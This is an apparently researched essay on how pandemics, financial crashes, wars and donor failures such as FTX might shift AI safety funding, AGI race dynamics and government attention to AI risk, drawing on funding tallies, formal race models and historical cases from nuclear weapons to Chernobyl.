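During Covid-19, governments and universities redirected research within months, and other medical research declined. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research in the life sciences*, analysed 3.6 million papers in the medical database PubMed, comparing subjects related to the disease with unrelated ones before and after the outbreak. Output on related subjects increased about 6.5-fold on average, while papers on unrelated subjects fell by 10 to 12 per cent. Publications reporting clinical trials fell by 24 per cent, and grants also moved away from unrelated work.

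Some of the pandemic's effects on research appeared later. Gao and colleagues (2021) surveyed senior scientists twice and found that by January 2021 their research hours had largely recovered, but they were starting fewer new projects. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, found that papers tend to have less influence the further their authors have moved from their earlier work, and that research on Covid-19 followed this pattern. A government that ordered thousands of scientists to switch to military AI or AI safety should therefore expect their work to have less influence at first.

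AI research seems to have suffered little from the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI published GPT-3, which it later developed into ChatGPT, in May 2020, during the first wave of lockdowns. Much of the field's money came from technology companies whose sales were rising, and its researchers could work from home. A pandemic that stopped power stations or killed many of the staff would disrupt the research more.

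### Who pays for AI research now

Company revenue and investors pay for most capability research. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. These sums greatly exceed what the companies spend on research, because much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers and some has nothing to do with AI.

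The companies increasingly need outside money to keep building. According to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), these four and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash from their operations. Every company except Microsoft had to draw on reserves or raise money. The five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

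Safety research outside the AI companies relies mainly on philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives a rough tally of the main donors, based partly on guesses:

| Donor | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
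| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller donors together | about $32 million | about $138 million |

Expected AI safety funding for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, including some money counted twice as it passes from one donor to another. The four largest technology companies plan to spend roughly 400 times as much on capital projects. That ratio exaggerates the gap between safety and capability research because the safety total omits AI companies' own safety teams and most government programmes, and the capital spending covers much more than research.

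Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides more than half of the total. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 grant round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the other $34 million. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

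A safety laboratory can therefore have several donors without being well protected. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. All three appear in Manifund's tally, and two of them draw on Moskovitz's fortune.

### The collapse of FTX

A major donor to AI safety has already failed suddenly. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched a charity, the Future Fund, led by Nick Beckstead, who had earlier argued that survivable disasters matter in the long run. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it could give up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for AI.

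FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, saying it would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Fortune (2022) reported that the status of all the fund's grants was unclear, including $15 million for Longview. FTX's administrators also tried to recover money that charities had already received, in order to repay creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $27 million, which was everything it had received from FTX and its charitable arm in 2022.

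FTX's bankruptcy forced charities to return grants, but Anthropic, an AI company that does both capability and safety research, kept the $500 million FTX had invested in it. That was far more than the Future Fund gave to all AI projects. FTX had received shares in return, so its administrators could recover the money by selling them, which they did in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

Open Philanthropy became the main replacement for FTX's funding. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants for work on AI, biosecurity or building the longtermist community, but it applied its usual standard and didn't guarantee funding. It had also paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much money the field had left, so some projects were delayed even if they eventually found support.

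Data on the following years are incomplete. A tally of grants by Jacco, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, implied that funding for work on long-term and existential risks fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024. After readers supplied figures from more donors, he withdrew his conclusion that total effective altruism funding was declining. Open Philanthropy's funding for AI grew while its funding for other global risks stayed about the same. But one reader pointed out that several groups working on those other risks had shrunk, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or similar disaster.

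Safety funding recovered within about two years of FTX's bankruptcy, for reasons that might not hold again. The Future Fund had provided only part of the field's money, and Open Philanthropy's main donors did not depend on FTX, whereas a general crash would reduce most donors' wealth at once. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and the resulting interest in AI probably brought in new donors.

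### Would a war favour military AI?

A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, would cost about $130 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026. A government that wanted better military AI quickly would probably direct or take over the companies' existing work rather than build a rival to it. If the war had also ruined the companies' customers and lenders, public money could become the largest remaining source of funding, which would give military officials much more say over what researchers did.

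The war in Ukraine fits this expectation. Since 2022 Ukraine has put money and engineers into drones that can steer themselves to a target when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. These drones are far from AGI, however, and a government might favour such weapons at the expense of general systems.

More military funding would not necessarily mean less safety research, because commanders want weapons that follow orders. DARPA (formerly ARPA) and the National Science Foundation already run AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study control, robustness and how AI systems arrive at their outputs. According to Manifund, the latest awards are worth about $1.5 million each over one year. These sums are small and come from a country that can still afford long-term research, so they are weak evidence of what a government would fund while its cities were under attack.

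The inference would be wrong if governments at war cut AI budgets to pay for food, medicine and repairs, much as medical funders moved grants to Covid-19. It would also be misleading if they spent more on military AI but put a growing share of the money into reliability and control.

### Would a crash hurt safety work first?

Microsoft cut oversight while expanding capabilities during the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023, which supports this fear. In January 2023 it announced 10,000 job cuts and, within a week, a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. By March it had eliminated its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members and helped designers anticipate harm from AI products. However, Microsoft kept other staff working on responsible AI, and the eliminated team had not worked on the alignment of advanced systems.

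After the financial crisis of 2008, foundation giving held up better than corporate research spending. American foundations lost about 17 per cent of their assets that year, according to the Foundation Center, but their giving fell by only about 2 per cent in 2009. Businesses in OECD countries cut their research spending by about 4.5 per cent. Foundations can draw on their endowments in a bad year, while companies have to satisfy shareholders and lenders. AI safety donors may be less steady than these foundations, because a few living people make most of the decisions. Coefficient Giving has also raised its AI commitments nearly sixfold in two years and could cut them just as fast.

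If Coefficient Giving halved its planned giving for 2026 and every other donor gave as planned, the total in Manifund's tally would fall by 27 per cent. Based on their latest quarter, the five technology companies would have to cut capital spending by about 14 per cent if lenders and investors stopped financing them and they did not draw on their reserves. A crash would probably also reduce their revenue and force a deeper cut.

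Multi-year grants would partly protect safety research for a while. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both could keep working through a short crash as long as their donor stayed solvent.

If investors withdrew during an AI downturn while donors kept giving, that would count strongly against the idea that safety suffers first. This may be tested soon. In a Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the large AI builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If safety grants then fell by a smaller percentage than spending on new models, the idea would look doubtful.

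A nuclear war could ruin donors and investors together, since both hold much of their wealth in technology shares that might become worthless. Governments would then be the only large source of money for any AI research. Safety researchers would have to convince officials to fund their work while those officials were trying to feed people and restore power.

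## Would states race harder for AGI or cooperate more?

Governments that funded AI research after a catastrophe would demand more or less caution depending partly on how much they feared each other. Brian Tomasik argues that most catastrophes would increase this fear and so lead to a race for AGI. The opposing view is that a shared disaster can bring enemies together.

### From disaster to war to race

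Tomasik's 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk contains an argument in four steps:

1. A catastrophe causes damage and social dislocation on a mass scale.
2. Dislocation makes war more likely.
3. War speeds up technology, often with public money. It also makes governments readier to take risks to be first, and it leaves a hostility that makes cooperation difficult.
4. Under these conditions, countries race to build whatever AGI they can get to work, when they could have built it carefully and compromised over the values it serves.

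Tomasik guessed that such a race could lead to an outcome 10 to 1,000 per cent worse than slow, careful development would, judged mainly by suffering. He also expected governments to build AGI or at least control it, because their armed forces would not leave something so dangerous to private companies. So far, in peacetime, companies have led AGI development.

The second step has the least support. Tomasik says that all the disasters in the Oxford survey seem likely to raise the risk of war, but his main evidence is that wars tend to cause more wars, as the First World War led to the Second. That is little evidence about pandemics or financial crashes. The Depression of the 1930s did help bring the Nazis to power, so an economic collapse contributed to at least one world war. Covid-19 worsened relations between the United States and China but did not lead them to fight.

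Each extra step in the causal chain also weakens the effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a severe pandemic raises the chance of a great-power war from 10 to 20 per cent, and that such a war raises the chance of a reckless race from 40 to 70 per cent. The war then makes a reckless race 30 percentage points more likely, while the pandemic makes it only 3 points more likely.

In 2015 Tomasik added a note saying that he no longer supported reducing existential risks other than those from AGI. He had come to think that some disasters, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, had a significant chance of causing extinction, and he feared that a surviving civilisation would spread suffering into space. He did not withdraw the claim that war would encourage a race for AGI.

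### What the history of the bomb suggests

The historical evidence for the third step comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Tomasik traces every one he lists to an international conflict. The Second World War led to the American and German programmes, and the Cold War to those of the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India was responding to its conflict with China, Pakistan to its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel to its wars with its neighbours.

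The political scientist Sagan (1996) wrote *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* to challenge this view, which he says most policymakers and scholars have shared. He accepts that it explains some cases well. Stalin demanded a bomb in the shortest possible time after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. South Africa built six bombs while it feared Soviet and Cuban forces in Angola, and destroyed them in 1991 once that threat had gone.

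Other cases fit less well. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, but India did not test one until 1974. Sagan puts more weight on pressure from Indian nuclear scientists and the unpopularity of Indira Gandhi's government at the time. He thinks France wanted the bomb largely as a symbol of its great-power status. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the older view on the grounds that security worries also lie behind these domestic and symbolic motives.

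Tomasik's list also leaves out countries that had reason to build a bomb and didn't. Sagan cites an estimate that in the mid-1990s about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build one quickly, and most had chosen not to. Japan and West Germany are especially relevant because war had devastated both, and they rebuilt under American protection without developing nuclear weapons of their own. After a catastrophe, a damaged country with a strong ally might leave developing AGI to that ally.

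The Manhattan Project shows that a government can race against a rival that isn't racing. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, although Germany had given up on having one in time for the war. The Americans tested their bomb two months after Germany surrendered. They went ahead despite concern that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Ord recounts in *The Precipice* that Edward Teller raised this possibility in 1942. His colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not happen, but some of them were still uneasy on the day of the test.

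Unlike the atomic bomb, AGI has private buyers. Companies already compete to build it in peacetime, and American politicians describe the competition with China as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that an advisory commission to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, but says that China does not yet seem intent on racing. A mathematical model from the think tank RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development. If much of the race exists without a war, a war would add less to it than it did in 1939. It could still turn commercial rivalry into a struggle that governments believed they must not lose.

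### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When it is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by cutting corners.
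- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team does not mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AGI. Its system works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Each team chooses the safety level *s* that maximizes its expected value, given what the others choose.

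Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to a rival, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team has also added ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it does 1/*n* of the time. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

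*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least as large as *en*.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ, matters. To win, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth less than *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can discourage the second team by setting *s* at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. A leader with a small lead over a bitter rival therefore wins but takes few precautions.

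The following table applies both versions to three powers before and after a disaster, with µ set at 1. The last column averages over all the leads that chance could produce.

| Situation | Rivals | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows capabilities | Risk if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 3 | 0.6 | 44% | 59% |
| A war embitters all three | 3 | 0.9 | 63% | 72% |
| A war embitters them and knocks one out | 2 | 0.9 | 44% | 63% |
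| A pandemic knocks one out, with no new bitterness | 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 48% |
| A shared disaster halves enmity | 3 | 0.3 | 0% | 37% |

The inputs are invented, so the percentages mean little in themselves, but the table illustrates how a disaster that removes a rival can weaken the race. When nobody knows the teams' capabilities, losing one of three rivals exactly cancels a 50 per cent rise in enmity, because the risk depends only on the number of rivals multiplied by the level of enmity. A disaster that left only one power able to build AGI would end the race.

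The size of the lead matters as much as the number of rivals. With enmity at 0.6, a leader whose lead is 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.5. A disaster that damaged the leader's laboratories and halved its lead would reduce the safety level to 0.25, while one that hit the second team and doubled the lead would allow complete safety. By this reasoning, if American companies were ahead, an earthquake in California could make the race more dangerous and one in China could make it safer.

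A catastrophe could also create rivals. Countries that now rely on American AI might start their own programmes if the United States could no longer supply or protect them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts spending towards speed.

### Where other models disagree

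Armstrong and colleagues leave out negotiation and the passage of time, and they assume that the leader always wins when capabilities are public. Models that relax these assumptions sometimes give different results.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose whether to use a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter enemies and the weaker one is not far behind, it may risk using an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If it is very far behind, or the enmity is only moderate, it waits. A disaster that set one power back by a year could therefore be more dangerous than one that set it back by twenty. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a bigger lead always makes the leader safer.

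The models also differ on the effect of secrecy, which a war would increase by cutting scientific contacts and making governments hide their work. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. They also note that overestimating a rival can lead a state to neglect safety, much as a mistaken fear of a German bomb could. In work that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes, Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a moderate pace.

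Survivors of one catastrophe might be more afraid of causing another, but theorists disagree about whether fear of AGI would stop a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk sustains racing and high risk rules it out. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, a higher risk of catastrophe enlarges the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it, provided the winner takes nearly everything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), self-interest can favour a moratorium if an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse for a state than subordination to its rival. A government that had just fought a nuclear war might see little difference between those outcomes. In the older model, *e* represents the same judgement, and a war between the leading AI powers would very likely raise it.

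*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such races. Its 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

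The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90 per cent maximum would behave more safely than those facing 60 per cent, and that cautious people would make safer choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The first pattern was fairly robust, but the second was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AGI disaster could hurt everyone.

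If governments imitate each other in the same way, their fear of a race could start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because it makes the country's opponents more likely to race too.

### The case for cooperation

Tomasik himself says a catastrophe might encourage cooperation, because factions often unite against a common enemy. He suggests that working together on climate change could prepare governments for the harder task of cooperating on AGI, an effect a friend of his compared to vaccination. He calls the idea extremely speculative.

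His psychological example is the Robbers Cave study. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to a summer camp in Oklahoma, divided them into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. Bringing them together for meals and films did not help. Relations improved only after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that would not start.

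In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry used Sherif's archives to argue that the staff had encouraged the conflict between the boys. She also described a camp Sherif had run in New York the year before, where the boys had made friends before the staff divided them. Those boys refused to turn on each other and became suspicious of the adults, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. The failed camp arguably gives a more hopeful picture of human nature than the famous one, but it suggests that whether groups turn on each other depends heavily on earlier friendships.

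Neither camp closely resembles a world after a catastrophe. The boys all got water once they had repaired the supply, and neither group could use the repair to dominate the other. Two governments might cooperate to restore food supplies while each still feared that the other would get AGI first. The camp staff could also choose the boys' tasks and keep order, and nobody would have that power over the governments.

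After the Second World War, governments created a permanent forum for cooperation, but they raced to build nuclear weapons rather than share control of the technology that mattered most to their security. The victors founded the United Nations in 1945 to prevent another such war, and in January 1946 the first resolution of its General Assembly set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. The United States proposed an international authority that would run the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. But the United States would keep its own bombs until the system was working, so the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

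The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better precedent for restraint. Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Yet both sides kept testing underground, and the Soviet Union went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the crisis to more than a thousand by 1970. The two governments had made an accidental war less likely while continuing to compete. Their cities were also still intact, and neither side had millions of dead to avenge, so the crisis is better evidence of how states respond to a near miss than to a catastrophe.

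Researchers have looked for similar effects after natural disasters. In August 1999 an earthquake killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey, and a smaller one struck Athens the following month. Greece and Turkey sent each other rescue teams and relations improved, but their foreign ministers had begun talks before either earthquake. The December 2004 tsunami hit two regions with separatist wars. In Aceh, the Indonesian government and the rebels signed a peace agreement within eight months, while in Sri Lanka the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over aid and were back at war by 2006. Ilan Kelman, who compared many such cases in *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012), concluded that disasters can speed up diplomacy that has already begun but do not create it.

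Statistical studies disagree about whether disasters lead to fighting. *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict* (Nel and Righarts, 2008) found that disasters made civil conflict more likely between 1950 and 2000, especially in poorer countries. *Don't Blame the Weather!* (Slettebak, 2012) found that countries hit by storms, floods and droughts had a lower risk of civil war. Both studies cover conflict within countries, and even the largest disasters in their data were tiny compared with a global catastrophe. Tomasik's second step requires that dislocation generally leads to war, and these studies give no good reason to assume it does.

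Whether states cooperate after a catastrophe probably depends more on blame than on the number of deaths. An earthquake or a volcanic eruption has no culprit, so survivors can treat it as a shared misfortune. A natural pandemic has none either, but governments may still accuse each other of starting or hiding it. A nuclear war has obvious culprits, who may also be the leading AI powers. Kelman's cases suggest that cooperation is most likely where rivals were already talking, and a war is the disaster most likely to have ended those talks.

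Survivors who wanted an agreement might also need the right balance of power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which the weaker state gives up a dangerous technology and the stronger one shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range. A catastrophe could move the gap into or out of that range.

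### When the race causes the war

The discussion so far has assumed that the disaster comes before the race. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that the approach of AGI would itself make war more likely. He is concerned about takeoff, the period when AI automates scientific research and technology starts to change very quickly. He says that, knowing nothing else, one might think such an upheaval equally likely to make nuclear war ten times more probable or ten times less. Even that would be alarming, because it would raise the expected risk about fivefold.

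He then goes through the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for why rational states fight when both could do better by striking a deal. One is that promises can be impossible to enforce. Suppose one country is about to gain AI that would let it overpower everyone else. Its rival might accept a promised share of the benefits in exchange for peace, but the country could later break that promise without fear of punishment. The rival may therefore attack while it still can.

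Hidden information is another reason. A state may overestimate its strength or conceal a new weapon, and faster research would give it more to conceal. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. Cotton-Barratt also worries about leaders who make mistakes under stress, refuse to compromise out of national pride, or hope that AI will let them rule without popular support.

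In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2011) use a formal model to show how a state can go to war because it expects a new military technology to shift the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues find several reasons to doubt that this would happen with AGI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. Strikes on data centres or cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues think the AGI race also makes war over Taiwan more likely, because of the island's chip factories.

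A war over AGI would probably affect its development more than other wars would. The attackers would aim at chip factories and data centres, so they might delay AGI by longer. The survivors would also have seen governments risk catastrophe over it. Soviet scientists were already working on an atomic bomb when Hiroshima proved that one was possible, which made their work far more urgent. A country that had lost a war over AGI could likewise decide that it urgently needed to build its own.

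Observers could also easily overestimate the effect of such a war on the race. The rivals would not have fought over AGI unless they were already hostile and close to building it, so some of the recklessness that followed would have come without the war. Estimating how much danger the war added would require a comparison with a world in which the same rivals kept racing in peace.

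## Do disasters make people and governments take other dangers more seriously?

A catastrophe that made rivals more hostile might also make them more careful. People who had seen one remote danger come true could find it easier to believe in others, and might then spend more on AI safety or accept stricter rules for AI developers. But they would have to draw a lesson about AI from a disaster that AI did not cause.

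### The dispute over warning shots

In a 2015 essay for GiveWell, Nick Beckstead considered whether a catastrophe might lead people to take other dangers more seriously, and he did not think this benefit would outweigh the harm. His main objection is that people learn about the danger that struck them but little about others. Advocates of biosecurity often cite the 1918 influenza, but people learned much less from it about the danger of nuclear weapons, and he saw no clear reason to think a deadlier pandemic would have taught them more. If the lesson stays that narrow, he argued, hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely large loss to accept in exchange for better preparation against a worse event of the same type.

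Even the narrow lesson of 1918 took a long time to have much effect. The historian Alfred Crosby called the 1918 flu America's forgotten pandemic. New viruses later revived the memory of it. In 1976, fear of a repeat led the US government to vaccinate more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and in 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza.

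Sören Mindermann, a reader, replied in the comments that the type of failure might matter more than the type of hazard. He wrote that the 1918 influenza was not a problem of global coordination, whereas reducing other global risks probably depends on countries working together. A catastrophe that happened because countries failed to coordinate could therefore prepare them for other coordination problems, such as a race for AGI, in which each side might prefer that everyone slow down but fear doing so alone.

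Beckstead did not share this intuition. He guessed that coordination failures had played a major part in many devastating wars, yet those wars seemed to have done little to help countries coordinate on climate change.

His example is weaker than it looks, because the institutions that came out of the Second World War gave later generations something to use against a danger few people had in mind in 1945. In 1988 two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. But emissions kept rising for decades afterwards, so a forum for cooperation did not ensure that governments would cooperate enough. Neither man offered more than an intuition and an example, but a large body of research covers the narrower question of when a disaster changes policy towards the hazard that caused it.

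### When a disaster changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems competing for officials' attention, solutions that experts have worked out, and political conditions, such as who is in power and what the public wants. A new policy becomes possible when the three come together. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes these moments as brief "policy windows".

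Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, set out his definition, under which a potential focusing event has four features:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible.
- The harm falls mainly on one place or group.
- Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

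Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will get. In *After Disaster* he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found they led to different kinds of politics. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, and the visible damage caused an outcry that ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and Americans were already deeply divided over nuclear power.

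Attention to a disaster often doesn't change policy. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, after which opposing groups flood the debate with competing accounts of the problem and policy seldom changes. They also cite research suggesting that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that officials act after they have built up experience of several similar events. Even when legislators pass a new law, they may have learned little, since they often just give existing programmes more money without asking whether they work.

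Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after a disaster, interest groups often try to widen an issue or contain it. This suggests that whether an unrelated disaster made people take the dangers of AI more seriously would depend heavily on advocates. After a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, some would call for better vaccines and others for control of all dangerous technologies. Only the second group would help with AI, and it would need workable proposals ready before the chance to enact them passed.

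Even if a disaster makes governments take other dangers more seriously, they may respond badly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government became much more worried about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, although the hijackers had used none. It invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. Leaders who came to fear AGI because of some other disaster could likewise misjudge the danger and, for instance, attack a rival's data centres.

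### What governments did after Covid-19

Many commentators expected Covid-19 to be a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it lacked most of the usual features. It spread over weeks, struck everywhere, and was known to health officials before most of the public had heard of it. It still received far more attention in Congress and *The New York Times* than SARS, Ebola or earlier new strains of influenza. Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response, including a relief package worth about $2 trillion. All of them dealt with the pandemic's immediate effects rather than changing policy to prevent another pandemic.

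Congress was then in the middle of the emergency, so its later actions are a fairer test. In March 2022 President Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics and other biological threats, and Congress did not provide it. That December Congress did pass a law creating a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the Trump administration left the office largely unstaffed in 2025. That August it also cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used American Covid-19 vaccines. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026.

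Other countries did more to keep preparations going, though with modest sums. In 2022 governments and foundations set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It raised about $2 billion in initial pledges, but the World Bank and WHO had estimated an international funding gap of about $10 billion a year.

The pandemic agreement is the closest thing to a direct test of Mindermann's idea, because Covid-19 involved an obvious failure of coordination. Rich countries bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over while poorer ones waited. WHO's members adopted the agreement, which is legally binding, in May 2025, but they could agree only by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. Rich countries want scientists to get data on new pathogens quickly and easily,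 while poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the resulting vaccines and drugs if they share such data.

KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reported that eight rounds of talks had produced little. A ninth round in November 2026 brought what negotiators called significant progress but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Negotiators hope to finish by May 2027, a year later than planned. Countries cannot ratify the pandemic agreement until then, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explained.

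Governments learned from Covid-19 that they needed to coordinate, since nearly all of WHO's members supported an agreement. But the pandemic also made coordination harder. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, told KBIA that poorer countries have "very bitter memories" of it, which is why they insist on firm guarantees. An agreement on AGI would cause a similar dispute, because countries without advanced AI would want a share of its benefits in return for accepting limits. Countries that had been abandoned in an earlier catastrophe would have little reason to rely on promises.

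There is little sign that Covid-19 made governments more careful about AI. Their interest in AI safety grew sharply in 2023, but the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier is a much more obvious cause. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, fits the warning-shot theory better. It required the government to assess several extreme dangers together, including pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies. RAND's assessment, published in 2024, included AI. The pandemic may have helped the law pass, but a report is a small result from a disaster that killed millions of people.

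### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after monitors in Sweden detected the radiation. By the end of September, governments had adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to report such accidents quickly and the other on helping each other afterwards. The reporting treaty took effect in October, six months after the explosion.

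Governments moved much faster than they did after Covid-19, and Kingdon's streams help to explain why. Diplomats had a solution ready, because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had been drawing up guidelines on both subjects since Three Mile Island. The treaties also required little of governments. Reporting an accident is a smaller demand than the one in the pandemic agreement, under which manufacturers would be asked to hand over roughly a fifth of their vaccines in an emergency.

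Chernobyl is also unusually direct evidence that a disaster can change how a leader sees a different danger. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, wrote twenty years later that the accident had opened his eyes and made it much easier to imagine what a nuclear bomb would do. In December 1987, he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles.

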